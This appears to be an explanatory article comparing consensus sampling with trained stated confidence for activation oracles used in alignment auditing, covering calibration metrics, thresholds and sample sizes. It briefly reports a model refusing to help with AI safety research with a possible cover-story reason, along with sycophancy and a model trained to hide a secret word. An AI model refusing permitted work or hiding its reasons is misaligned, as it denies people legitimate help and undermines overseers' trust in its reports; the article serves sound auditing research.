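# Consensus sampling or training a model to express uncertainty: accuracy, calibration and cost

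## Why a model's answers need a measure of confidence

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions, in plain sentences, about the internal state of another language model. Researchers use it in interpretability, the study of what the numbers inside a neural network represent, and in alignment auditing, where auditors check a model for hidden knowledge or unwanted aims before others rely on it. A wrong answer looks just like a right one, and the person who asked usually has no independent way to tell them apart. The two main remedies are to ask the same question many times and trust an answer only when the samples agree, or to train the oracle to express how sure it is.

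### What an activation oracle takes in and how it learns

A language model splits text into small pieces called tokens, and each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, or vector. These vectors, called activations, can hold information that never appears in the text the model writes, but people cannot read them directly. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, December 2025) describes models that translate activations into words. The idea came from LatentQA, an earlier method for training a model to answer questions about activations. Researchers had previously tried LatentQA only on narrow tasks.

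The procedure starts with the target model, the one under examination. The researcher runs it on some text and records its activations at one layer, for one token or several. The oracle then receives a prompt of its own, which contains the number of that layer, one placeholder token for each recorded vector, and a question, for example whether the text expresses a positive sentiment. After the oracle's second layer, the software adds each recorded vector to the oracle's own activation at the matching placeholder. If h is the oracle's activation at that position and v the recorded vector, the new activation is

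h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

where ‖h‖ and ‖v‖ are the lengths of the two vectors. The target model thus contributes only a direction, and the formula scales that direction to the size of the oracle's own activation. From this point the oracle generates its answer as any chat model would.

An oracle typically starts as a copy of the target model. Karvonen and colleagues trained theirs on about one million examples, each of which pairs some activations and a question with the correct answer. In 600,000 of them, the oracle predicts the words just before or just after the place the activations came from. Another 336,000 are yes-or-no questions adapted from seven existing datasets, such as whether a statement is true. In the last 64,000, the target model has been given an instruction, such as to behave like a pirate, and the oracle answers questions about the target's behaviour from the target's activations.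 Training takes only about ten hours on a single H100 processor for Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba.

The tests were much harder than the training tasks. In one, Taboo, the target model has learned to give hints about a secret word without writing it, and the oracle has to name the word. The oracle succeeded 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. On three of four auditing tasks, the oracles matched or beat the best earlier method of any kind. An activation oracle can therefore be the best tool available for a task and still be wrong about four times out of five. Accuracy also varies widely with the oracle and the set-up. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested four oracles on the secret-word task and found that they were right on between 17% and 65% of the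 samples.

### Wrong answers without any sign of doubt

Karvonen and colleagues name an important limitation of their oracle. Because they did not train it to express uncertainty, it "will frequently produce an answer even when confidence is low". The training data help to explain why. A question about a system prompt has a written answer in the dataset whether or not the activations contain enough information to find it, so the oracle learns to produce something of the right form. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) conclude that the question-and-answer part of the data may directly reward guessing when the relevant information is absent.

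The guesses can be far off. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, gave an oracle activations from a model that was working on a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, and asked what alternatives the model was considering. The oracle replied, "the number of eggs laid by the first and second hens". They also asked oracles which number a model was about to give as the result of a sum. The reply was "the number 10" both when the true result was −8369 and when it was 138. They note that the right number may have ranked high among the answers the oracle did not give, but they did not test this. Other answers in the study were too vague to be right or wrong.

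Small changes in wording can also reverse an answer. In *Reading Between the Layers*, an update on a research project that gave oracles activations from several layers at once, adding "Hi" before the question "Does this model provide harmful information?" changed the oracle's answer from yes to no. Neither answer came with any indication that it was so sensitive to wording.

In a test like Taboo, the researchers can check an oracle's answer because they planted the secret themselves. A real audit has no answer key, and a plausible answer proves little, since an oracle is itself a capable language model. In its account of the work, Anthropic gives the example of a target model that has noticed several things about a user without concluding that the user is Irish. An oracle might draw that conclusion itself and present it as the target model's belief. Anthropic warns that, in the worst case,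 oracles "might confabulate plausible guesses".

Torrielli and colleagues point out that the proposed uses of oracles end in a yes-or-no decision, such as whether an auditor flags or releases a model, or whether a monitoring system allows or removes an output. The auditor or system makes this decision by comparing the confidence in an answer with a threshold. If the confidence does not match how often the answers are right, the threshold is in the wrong place, and the auditor either acts on confident errors or discards good answers.

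Developers already use oracles in this way. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a case in which the model refused to help with AI safety research and gave a reason that made little sense in context. The auditors were somewhat concerned that the reason was a cover story. An activation oracle produced phrases such as "Dialogue structure with harmful request requiring refusal", which supported the view that the model did perceive the request as harmful. The auditors also had evidence from recognisable patterns in the activations, and they used the oracle as corroboration. An auditor with the oracle alone would have had only a few suggestive phrases, without knowing how often such phrases are true.

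### Two remedies

Consensus sampling does not change the model. The user asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the generation so that the answers can differ, and calculates the agreement rate, which is the share of attempts that give the most common answer. If the rate reaches a threshold, the user trusts that answer, and otherwise discards it. An answer with firm support in the activations should recur more often than a guess, because guesses should scatter over many possible answers. Bauer and colleagues recommend such a filter for activation oracles, after a test in which it kept about a fifth of the answers and 94.3% of those were right, compared with 46.6% without the filter. The method requires several generations for every question, and it cannot detect an error that the model makes every time. For example, an oracle that answered "10" to every sum in all its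 samples would have a perfect agreement rate.

The other remedy is to train the model to write its own confidence next to the answer, as a probability, a label such as "low" or a phrase of doubt. This requires only one generation per answer. Jakkli and colleagues recommend this sort of training for activation oracles, so that an oracle would express uncertainty where it now gives vague or invented answers. It is difficult to decide what the training should reward. If it rewards only right answers, guessing is never worse than expressing doubt, and the model learns to guess. If it rewards doubt too much, the model learns to hedge on questions it could have answered. The training objective therefore has to balance the two rewards, and it also needs some way to establish which answers were right, which is a serious obstacle for oracles. In the forum version of *Building Better Activation Oracles*,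 Bauer and colleagues report that they tried to train hallucination and vagueness out of their oracles, using another language model to judge the answers. They saw no significant gains and had trouble getting the judge to label the answers correctly. They were not training for stated confidence, so the result does not count directly against the idea, but anyone who tries it on open-ended questions about activations will also need a source of correct labels.

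Neither remedy is specific to activations. Here, an oracle means any model that people ask questions when they cannot easily check its answers. An activation oracle is the clearest case, because no one else can read the activations it describes. A model that answers a medical or historical question for someone who cannot look it up is a similar case.

### How to measure a confidence

Accuracy, the simplest measure, is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. It does not measure confidence. A model cannot raise its accuracy by declining to answer some questions, even if every answer it withholds would have been wrong.

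Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated model gets 80% of the answers right when its confidence is 80%. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), where zero is perfect. To compute it, one sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, finds the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages these differences, weighting each group by its number of answers.

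AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 means that the confidence is useless for telling them apart, and 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving all of them would not change it.

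The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better. A right answer at 90% adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the sum, and a wrong answer at 90% adds 0.81, so confident errors raise the score sharply.

Once a user picks a threshold and discards every answer with lower confidence, coverage is the share of questions that still have an answer, and precision is the share of the remaining answers that are right. Raising the threshold lowers coverage or leaves it unchanged. It raises precision only if the confidence carries some information about which answers are right.

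A small example shows how far these measures can disagree. A model answers ten questions and gets five right. Two methods then report a confidence for each answer. Report A gives 50% to all ten, and Report B gives 90% to the right ones and 80% to the wrong ones.

| | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence of the five right answers | 50% | 90% |
| Confidence of the five wrong answers | 50% | 80% |
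| Accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.45 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.325 |

In Report A, every answer has a confidence of 50% and half of the answers are right, so the ECE is zero. Every pair of a right and a wrong answer is tied in confidence, so the AUROC is 0.5. Each answer has a squared error of 0.5² = 0.25, so the Brier score is 0.25. In Report B, the answers at 90% confidence are all right, which leaves a gap of 0.1 between confidence and accuracy, and the answers at 80% are all wrong, which leaves a gap of 0.8. Each group holds half of the answers, so the ECE is (0.1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.45. Every right answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one, so the AUROC is 1. The Brier score is the average of 0.1² = 0.01 and 0.8² = 0.64, which is 0.325.

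Report A has the better ECE and Brier score, but it doesn't help the user choose among the answers. Report B's confidence values perfectly separate the right answers from the wrong ones. A threshold of 85% keeps five answers, all of them right, for a coverage of 50% and a precision of 100%. A method can therefore be well calibrated without being able to pick out right answers, or the reverse. For example, an activation oracle that is right on 21% of secret words could attach "21%" to every answer and be almost perfectly calibrated, but the auditor would not know which answers to believe.

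Report B's fault is also easier to fix than Report A's. A user who tested Report B on a few questions with known answers would soon notice that the answers given 90% are right and those given 80% are wrong, and could relabel the confidences accordingly. Relabelling cannot fix Report A, because it gives every answer the same confidence. The Brier score penalizes both faults, so a single score does not show which one a method has. In this example, Report A's 0.25 comes entirely from its failure to separate right answers from wrong ones, and Report B's 0.325 entirely from its bad calibration. Even the ECE needs some care, because it depends on how the answers are grouped by confidence. If one wide group ran from 80% to 100%, Report B would have an average confidence of 85% against an accuracy of 50%, and its ECE would drop to 0.35 even though its confidences were unchanged.

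Bauer and colleagues found something close to Report B in practice when they tested whether an activation oracle could tell if a model was being sycophantic (bending its answer to please the user). Oracles built on Qwen models tend to answer "No" to such questions regardless of the case, and accuracy was 0.50, no better than chance. But the difference between the oracle's internal scores for "Yes" and "No" was higher in the sycophantic cases, with an AUROC of 0.83. (This AUROC is calculated as defined above, but compares sycophantic with other cases instead of right with wrong answers.) The scores therefore helped distinguish sycophantic cases, but the cut-off for answering "Yes" was in the wrong place. Bauer and colleagues think this largely explains why Jakkli and colleagues had found oracles so weak at the task. It may not be the whole explanation, since the earlier study also reported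 an AUROC of at most 0.60, though on only twenty prompts.

### When to answer and when to abstain

A confidence becomes useful once it decides something, and where the threshold should lie depends on what an error costs. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points, and abstention, which means declining to answer or withholding the answer from the user, earns 0. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected score for giving it is

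p · 1 − (1 − p) · c

Giving the answer beats abstaining when this is greater than zero, which means p > c(1 − p), or p(1 + c) > c. The rule is therefore to answer only if

p > c/(1 + c)

If the penalty for a wrong answer is three times the reward for a right one (c = 3), the confidence threshold for answering is 3/4, or 75%. If the penalty is nine times the reward, the threshold is 90%. With no penalty (c = 0), the threshold is zero and the best policy is to answer everything, as it is for any model scored only on accuracy.

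The value of c is a judgement about the consequences of an error, which the model cannot make. An auditor who uses an oracle's answer only to decide where to look next loses little if it is wrong, and may set c below 1. An auditor who would hold back a release because of the answer should set c much higher. Abstaining may also have a drawback, such as the hours someone then spends on a slower method. If the penalty for abstaining is a points, the same steps give a threshold of (c − a)/(1 + c). With c = 3 and a = 1, the threshold falls from 75% to 50%.

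The rule assumes that p is the real probability of being right, so it depends on calibration. Consider the ten answers above with c = 3. Report A assigns every answer 50% confidence, which is below the threshold, so the user abstains throughout and scores 0. Report B assigns every answer more than 75%. A user who trusts these numbers gives all ten answers, gains 5 points, loses 15 and ends at −10. With c = 9, the same user gives no answers, since none of the confidences exceeds 90%, and misses 5 available points. After relabelling, Report B would earn all 5 points in both cases. Good separation makes those points available, but the user needs calibration to collect them with a threshold fixed in advance.

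The calculation also works in reverse: a threshold t implies a penalty for errors of c = t/(1 − t), relative to the value of a right answer. Someone who trusts an answer only when at least 80% of the samples agree is therefore treating an error as four times as bad as a right answer is good. This holds only if answers with 80% agreement are right about 80% of the time, which counting samples doesn't guarantee.

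## How to run consensus sampling on one model

Consensus sampling grew out of a method for improving accuracy. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), a model works through the same problem up to 40 times, and the most common final answer is chosen. On maths problem sets such as GSM8K and AQuA, this vote raised the accuracy of the larger models by 12 to 18 percentage points over a single chain of reasoning. The vote returns the most common answer however small its lead, while consensus sampling also takes the size of the lead into account.

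The procedure is as follows:

1. Ask the question k times in separate runs, at a temperature above zero. (Temperature is the setting that controls how random the generation is.)
2. Reduce each output to a form in which two answers either match or don't: a single word, a final number, or a group of texts with the same meaning.
3. Count the answers and calculate the agreement rate.
4. Keep that answer if the agreement rate reaches a threshold, or report the rate as the probability that the answer is right.

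Each run of an activation oracle uses the same recorded activations and the same question, so runs differ only in the random choices made during generation. The agreement rate therefore cannot show whether an answer depends on the exact wording of the question. The oracle that switched from yes to no when someone added "Hi" might have answered yes in every sample without "Hi" and no in every sample with it.

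### Making the answers comparable

A simple rule is enough for one-word answers. On the secret-word task, Torrielli and colleagues take the first of the twenty candidate words that appears in each output, so "moon" and "The secret word is moon" both count as "moon". If no candidate appears, they take the output's first word. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) uses pattern matching to extract the final answers to maths problems and standardises how they are written. For other questions, it has a second language model extract a short answer from each output and group the results.

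The rule also has to cover outputs without an answer. One of the oracles that Torrielli and colleagues tested returned an empty text 14% of the time. Suppose three of ten outputs are "moon" and the other seven are empty. The agreement rate for "moon" is 30% if the empty outputs count and 100% if the user leaves them out. They should count, since an oracle that mostly returns nothing has given "moon" little support. Samples can also agree on a useless reply. Wrong answers in that study were mostly generic words such as "secret" or "password", and ten samples can easily agree on one of those. A user who knows which replies are useless can list them in advance and treat a consensus on any of them as an abstention.

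Exact matching makes the agreement rate too low when the answers are whole sentences, because two sentences can differ in every word and mean the same thing. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, describe a less strict score that uses a classifier to estimate the probability that two answers contradict each other. The confidence in an answer is one minus that probability, averaged over comparisons with the other samples. Their open software package includes this score and several others, and the ranking of the scores varied considerably between datasets.

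Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning before counting them. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in 2023, and the best-known version is in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024). That version draws ten answers at temperature 1. A second model then receives the question and two of the answers, and checks whether the first answer entails the second, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. It repeats the check in the other direction, and the two answers share a group only if each entails the other. The input must include the question because "Paris" by itself is not a claim and cannot entail anything.

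The two-way check is useful for oracles, whose answers are often vague. "The model is adding 40 and 98" entails "The model is doing arithmetic", but the reverse does not hold, so the two go into separate groups and the vague answer adds no support to the specific one. Each new answer needs to be compared with only one member of each existing group. Grouping takes more comparisons when the answers vary more, from nine when ten answers share one meaning to 45 when all ten have different meanings.

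The grouping model can also make mistakes. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some samples gave 1998 and others 1 October 1998. The method put these compatible answers in separate groups and flagged the answer as unreliable. The opposite mistake, merging answers that differ, may be worse for a filter because it counts conflicting answers as agreement. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gives the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes incorrectly answers KRAS G12D. A grouping rule based on general similarity could easily miss the one-letter difference.

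A long answer makes many claims, and two samples may agree on only some of them. Farquhar and colleagues had a model split biographies written by GPT-4 into separate claims and write questions that each claim would answer. They sampled three new answers to each question and checked whether these agreed with the original claim. An auditor could check a paragraph from an activation oracle in the same way, though this would take several questions per claim and several samples per question.

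### Why count samples instead of using one probability

A language model assigns a probability to any text it writes, which is the product of the token probabilities. One generation is enough to compute it, but it covers only one wording of an answer, which is why it can be worth sampling ten times instead. Suppose a model, asked for the capital of France, writes "Rome" with probability 0.35, "Paris" with 0.30, "It's Paris" with 0.20 and "The capital of France is Paris" with 0.15. The most probable text is wrong, yet the model names Paris 65% of the time.

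In general, the probability of a meaning c, given a question x, is the sum over all texts s that express it:

P(c | x) = Σ P(s | x), for all s in c

Sampling can estimate the sum without a list of every possible wording, which nobody could write. Each sample falls into the Paris group with probability 0.65, whatever its wording, so the group's share of the samples estimates the sum. Length also distorts the probability of a single text. A sentence of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a total probability of only 0.12, even if the model would express the same meaning every time.

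Semantic entropy condenses the shares of all the groups into one number:

SE = −Σ P(c | x) · ln P(c | x)

In the simplest version, P(c | x) is the number of samples in the group divided by k. The entropy is zero if all samples mean the same thing and rises as they spread across groups. If ten samples split into two groups of five, the entropy is 0.69. If five agree and the other five all differ, it is 1.50. The agreement rate is 50% in both cases, so the entropy also reflects how the other answers are distributed. Across 30 combinations of model and task, Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy, against 0.691 for an entropy computed from the probabilities of individual texts.

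Entropy is useful for ranking answers, but a user can't read it as the chance that an answer is right. Bouchard and Chauhan rescale it to run from 0 to 1 by dividing it by its largest possible value and subtracting the result from 1. On this scale, the even split between two answers scores 0.70, although at most half of those samples can be right if the question is factual and the two answers differ. The agreement rate of 50% is much easier to interpret here.

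### A threshold or a probability

The agreement rate can serve as a filter as long as answers with more agreement tend to be right more often. The user can find a suitable threshold by trying several on questions with known answers. The number of samples limits the choice of threshold. With five samples, the rate moves in steps of 20 percentage points, so a threshold of 90% requires all five to agree.

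Even such a coarse filter can remove many errors. In *NoisyCoconut*, Jerge and Evans (2026) sort answers by how many of five attempts agree, from two to all five. Their attempts differ because they add random noise to the model's internal state, whereas ordinary sampling chooses tokens at random. On reasoning problems, requiring all five attempts to agree cut error rates from 40–70% to below 15%.

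The rate must also be well calibrated to be read as a probability. Nakkiran and colleagues tested its calibration in over 650 combinations of model, dataset and answer style, with 50 samples per question at temperature 1. Base models, which are trained only to predict text, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly. Chat models, which are trained further, were often overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this difference to the training objective. Suppose a base model gives its most common answer 70% of the time where that answer is right only 60% of the time. Shifting a little probability away from that answer would lower the model's training loss. They argue that pretraining removes such mismatches if they are easy to learn. Reinforcement learning, which rewards whole answers, does not guarantee this.

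Reasoning before answering also worsened calibration, sometimes by making models underconfident. When base models reasoned step by step through GSM8K school maths problems, the most common answer was almost always right but often won by a small margin. A threshold of 80% would discard many of these correct answers. An activation oracle falls between these cases, since it starts as a chat model and then learns from written answers by predicting their text. It would be unwise to assume that its calibration is good or bad without a test.

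Using the same samples to choose the answer and to score it causes a smaller distortion. Suppose a model gives each of two answers half the time. In ten samples, one answer will usually be ahead by chance, so the average agreement rate is 62% instead of 50%. With twenty samples it is 59%. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this bias by choosing the answer on one set of samples and measuring its share on another. This leaves fewer samples for each step, and the method still measures only how often the model repeats an answer.

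### The agreement filter on an activation oracle

The clearest example of the filter at work on an activation oracle comes from Bauer and colleagues. They drew ten answers per case at temperature 1 on the secret-word task. With a threshold of 0.8 for the agreement rate, the filter raised the share of right answers from 46.6% to 94.3%, at a coverage of 19.4%. For 1,000 cases, this works out as follows:

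| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 183 | 11 | 194 |
| Discarded | 283 | 523 | 806 |
| All cases | 466 | 534 | 1,000 |

The table assumes that the most common of the ten answers is right about as often as a single answer. The filter removes 523 of 534 errors, but it also discards 283 right answers. It keeps 183 right answers, which is about two fifths of the right answers and 18.3% of all cases. About 35% of the discarded answers are right. Getting the 183 right answers takes 10,000 generations, or about 55 for each.

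Whether the filter is worth using depends on the penalty c for an error, with a right answer again worth 1 point. Accepting everything scores 466 − 534c and the filter scores 183 − 11c, so the filter is better if c is above 283/523, or about 0.54. For an auditor who considers an error three times as bad as a right answer is good, accepting everything loses 1,136 points and the filter gains 150. For an auditor who only wants leads to follow up, the filter may be worse than accepting everything.

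The 94.3% is also an average over the kept answers. Accuracy is probably higher for answers with full agreement and lower for those that just reached eight out of ten. An auditor who needs 90% certainty about each answer would have to check the accuracy of the eight-out-of-ten group separately before trusting it.

### How many samples

The agreement rate is an estimate, and a small number of samples makes it a noisy one. Suppose that a model gives a certain answer with probability p. The share of k independent samples with that answer has a standard error of

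√(p(1 − p)/k)

If a model gives an answer 60% of the time, the standard error of that answer's share of the samples is about 15 percentage points with ten samples and 11 with twenty. With ten samples, its measured share can therefore easily be 50% or 70%, and 80% is not rare.

The binomial distribution gives the exact chance that an answer passes the filter. The table shows it for a threshold of 80% and three numbers of samples:

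| How often the model gives the answer | At least 4 of 5 | At least 8 of 10 | At least 16 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 9% | 1% | 0.03% |
| 60% | 34% | 17% | 5% |
| 80% | 74% | 68% | 63% |
| 90% | 92% | 93% | 96% |

With ten samples, consensus sampling blocks nearly all answers that the model gives 40% of the time and passes 93% of those it gives 90% of the time. It passes one in six of those the model gives 60% of the time. An answer that the model gives at exactly the threshold rate may pass or fail, however many samples one draws. These rates measure only how often the model repeats an answer, so a wrong answer that it gives 90% of the time also passes 93% of the time, and drawing more samples makes it slightly more likely to pass.

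The returns from extra samples diminish quickly, since halving the standard error takes four times as many samples. When Torrielli and colleagues computed the agreement rate for the Qwen3-8B oracle, the ECE was 0.240 with the first three samples, 0.131 with five, 0.069 with ten and 0.057 with twenty. The AUROC hardly changed after five samples, so ranking answers takes fewer samples than estimating a probability.

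### Stopping early

Many questions don't need all k samples. If the filter requires eight matching answers out of ten, the user can stop as soon as one answer has occurred eight times. The user can also stop once three samples differ from the leading answer, because no answer can then reach eight. This happens after four samples if they all differ from each other. Stopping early gives the same decisions as drawing all ten samples, and it saves the most samples when the answers vary widely. The saving should be considerable in a test like that of Bauer and colleagues, where the filter rejects four fifths of the cases.

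Most published stopping rules aim instead to find the winner of the vote with as few samples as possible. Aggarwal and colleagues proposed an influential one in 2023, and *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) gives its formula. Suppose the leading answer has v₁ votes and the second has v₂. The rule initially treats all values of θ, the leader's true share of the votes between those two answers, as equally likely. After the votes, θ follows a Beta(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1) distribution, and sampling stops when the probability that θ exceeds 0.5 is high enough. With four votes to none, that probability is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 96.9%. A user who requires 95% would stop after four identical answers, or at six votes to one if a single sample disagreed.

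Four identical answers are good evidence of which answer leads, but much weaker evidence that its share is above 80%. An answer with a true share of 60% comes up four times in a row 13% of the time. *BARS* (2026) compares stopping rules, including one that estimates the share itself. This rule adds one vote to every answer seen so far and one for an answer not yet seen, and stops when the leader's share of this total reaches a threshold. If all samples agree, it stops after eight samples at a threshold of 90% and after eighteen at 95%. It better suits someone who intends to discard answers with weak support, but it loses much of the reduction in samples that stopping early provides.

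A simpler rule stops when the last few answers are all the same. It is easy to apply, but *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) criticises it for ignoring the cumulative counts. More generally, checking after every sample gives a lucky streak more chances to end the sampling, so the agreement rate at the moment of stopping tends to be too high. An ordinary confidence interval does not account for these repeated checks. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) describes two newer rules that do. One certifies that an answer has an absolute majority and the other that it is the single most likely answer, both with error bounds that hold whenever the user stops.

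Other methods save samples by dividing a fixed number of them among many questions. They estimate how difficult each question is and draw more samples for the uncertain ones. This makes more sense for getting as many votes right as possible than for filtering, because a filter will reject most of the hard questions anyway.

### Choosing the temperature

At each step, a language model computes a score for every possible next token, and the software divides these scores by the temperature T before converting them to probabilities. A token with probability p at T = 1 gets a weight of p^(1/T), and the software rescales the weights to add up to 1. Lowering the temperature therefore increases the probability of the most likely token, while raising it shifts probability towards less likely tokens.

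Temperature can change the agreement rate drastically. Suppose a one-token answer has probability 0.6 at T = 1 and forty other answers have probability 0.01 each. The leading answer comes up 99% of the time at T = 0.5, but only 16% of the time at T = 2, because the forty unlikely answers together outweigh it. With an agreement threshold of 80%, the leading answer almost always passes at the low temperature and almost never at the high one, although it is equally likely to be right in both cases.

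A temperature that is too low makes the samples agree on everything, including guesses, and one that is too high makes them disagree even on questions the model can answer. Torrielli and colleagues propose a rule for finding a suitable value in between. If the agreement rate is a calibrated probability, its average must equal the accuracy, so the user runs the whole procedure at several temperatures on cases with known answers and picks the temperature where the average agreement rate is closest to the share of right answers. For example, if the accuracy is about 40% at every temperature and the average agreement rate is 70% at T = 0.7, 55% at T = 1.0 and 42% at T = 1.3, the rule selects 1.3.

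This corrects only overall overconfidence or underconfidence. An oracle with the same agreement rate on every question could satisfy the rule perfectly, but that rate would not help anyone choose among its answers. Overconfidence on some questions can also cancel out underconfidence on others. In the study, five labelled secret words were enough to choose a good temperature, but each word had 300 samples (100 prompts for the target model, each with three wordings of the oracle's question), making 1,500 labelled cases in total. When no labels are available, Torrielli and colleagues suggest T = 1.0 as a safe default.

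Temperature matters less to a user who needs only a ranking. Farquhar and colleagues judged semantic entropy mainly by how well it separates right answers from wrong ones, and did not find it very sensitive to the details of sampling. Similarly, between T = 0.3 and T = 1.0, the Qwen3-8B oracle's ECE fell from 0.334 to 0.057, while its AUROC rose only from 0.784 to 0.829. A fixed threshold may still be wrong at a new temperature, so a user who changes the temperature should recheck the threshold.

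### How many labelled cases a claimed precision needs

A precision such as 94.3% is an estimate from a limited number of kept answers. If a filter keeps 100 answers and 94 are right, the 95% confidence interval for its precision is about 87% to 98%. With 1,000 kept answers and 943 right, the interval is about 93% to 96%.

The smallest test requires every kept answer to be right. If the true precision were only 90%, the chance of 29 right answers in a row would be 0.9²⁹, or just under 5%. So 29 kept answers without an error support a claim of at least 90% precision at 95% confidence. The same calculation gives 59 answers for a claim of 95% and 299 for a claim of 99%. At a coverage of 19.4%, the user has to run the procedure on about 150, 300 and 1,540 cases to get these numbers of kept answers. Only the kept answers need labels, but estimating how many right answers the filter discards requires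 labeling a sample of the discarded ones too.

Many good filters would fail such a small test. A filter with a true precision of 94.3% gets 29 answers right in a row only 18% of the time. To have an 80% chance of showing that its precision is above 90%, the user needs about 260 kept answers, with some errors allowed, which takes about 1,300 cases in total.

These numbers are also valid only if the cases are independent, which is often untrue for oracles. On the secret-word task of Torrielli and colleagues, the Qwen3-8B oracle was right 83% of the time when the word was "moon" and 12% when it was "rock". Its overall accuracy was 40% over 6,000 cases, which would have a standard error of 0.6 percentage points if the cases were independent. The differences between the twenty words imply a standard error of about 4.6 points. For a claim about untested secret words, the sample size is therefore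 closer to twenty than to 6,000, and a user who can label only a limited number of cases should add more words before adding more prompts per word. The cases used to check the precision should also be different from those used to choose the threshold and the temperature, since the setting that scored best on one set of cases probably did so partly by luck.

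## When agreement is wrong, and what other models add

The agreement rate measures only how often a model repeats an answer, so a filter based on it keeps any falsehood the model has learned as firmly as a fact. Suppose a model is asked 1,000 questions. It has learned the right answer to 500 and a wrong answer to 50, repeats both equally often, and guesses at the other 450. A good filter discards the guesses and keeps about 550 answers, of which 500 are right, a precision of 91%. A stricter threshold or more samples won't raise the precision, because the filter loses learned truths and learned falsehoods at the same rate. Raising it further requires information beyond the answer counts.

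### Errors that a model repeats every time

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how common such errors are in nine sizes of Qwen and Llama chat models, using science and trivia questions. For each question, the study took the model's answer at temperature zero and drew fifteen more at temperature 0.5. It counted a self-consistent error if all sixteen had the same meaning and were wrong. Errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models grew, but self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly. An agreement filter would therefore miss a larger share of a larger model's errors. The temperature was fairly low, so some of these consistent wrong answers might have varied at the more usual setting of 1.

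On four models, semantic entropy separated right answers from inconsistent errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. For self-consistent errors, the AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54, which is chance level or worse. Much of this drop follows from the definition, because the researchers selected self-consistent errors for their nearly perfect agreement. Some right answers vary a little, so these errors can even show more agreement than right answers do.

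Methods that do not count answers also did worse on self-consistent errors. One method asks the model whether its own answer is true and uses the probability of "True" as the score. Its AUROC was 0.67 to 0.85 on inconsistent errors and 0.53 to 0.75 on self-consistent ones. The best single-model method was a probe, a small classifier trained on labelled examples to recognise errors from the model's activations. It still reached 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors when its training and test questions came from the same dataset. The activations therefore contain some information about which repeated answers are wrong, but extracting it requires labels, which the user of an oracle often lacks.

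### Training that narrows the answers

Some agreement comes from the later stages of training. In *The Alignment Tax*, Mingyi Liu (2026) drew ten answers from a chat model, at temperature 1, to each of the 790 questions in TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions. On 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into a single group. The agreement rate is 100% for each of these questions, so it can't separate right answers from wrong ones on this subset, where its AUROC is 0.5.

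Liu then compared versions of the same model. For Qwen3-14B, the share of questions with a single group was 1.0% before the training that turns it into a chat model and 28.5% after it. In a model from the Mistral family, the share rose at both stages of training that Liu compared. It went from zero in the base model to 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written answers, and then to 4.0% after direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer.

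The size of the effect depends on the training recipe. The share was 5.5% for Llama-3.2-3B and only 0.5% for Tulu-3, which also went through preference training. It also depends on how the answers are grouped. A rule that compares pairs of adjacent words gives the 40%, and a rule that compares numerical representations of meaning gives 79%. Raising the temperature helps only a little. The share fell from 62% at T = 0.3 to 38% at T = 1.5. If a model gives one answer a probability close to 1, a modest change in temperature leaves that probability close to 1.

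Extra agreement does harm when it falls on wrong answers. On 200 of these TruthfulQA questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of just 0.51, far below the average of 0.790 that Farquhar and colleagues found across their tasks. TruthfulQA is an unfavourable test because it collects questions to which many people, and therefore many training texts, give the same wrong answer. Where all samples agreed, Liu got a weak but better-than-chance AUROC of 0.603 from the model's average uncertainty about the next token, which takes only one generation to compute.

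An activation oracle may inherit this narrowness from the chat model it started as, although it is then trained to imitate written answers, the kind of training that reduced diversity least in Liu's comparison. An auditor could check by sampling ten answers per question and comparing the oracle's accuracy with the share of questions on which all ten agree. If an oracle is unanimous on 60% of questions and right on 40% of all questions, at least a third of its unanimous answers are wrong.

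### Changing the question

A model can repeat an error under one wording and give the right answer under another. *Rethinking LLM Uncertainty* (Feng, Htut and colleagues, 2024) uses this to estimate a single model's confidence. Its method generates several versions of a question, some restating it and others approaching the same fact from a different side, and gives each version to a separate copy of the model. In every round, each copy sees the question and answer of another copy that disagrees with it, and may revise its own answer. The process ends when all copies agree, when none has changed its answer for two rounds, or at a fixed limit. The method then calculates confidence from the spread of the final answers, giving less weight to copies that changed their answers more often.

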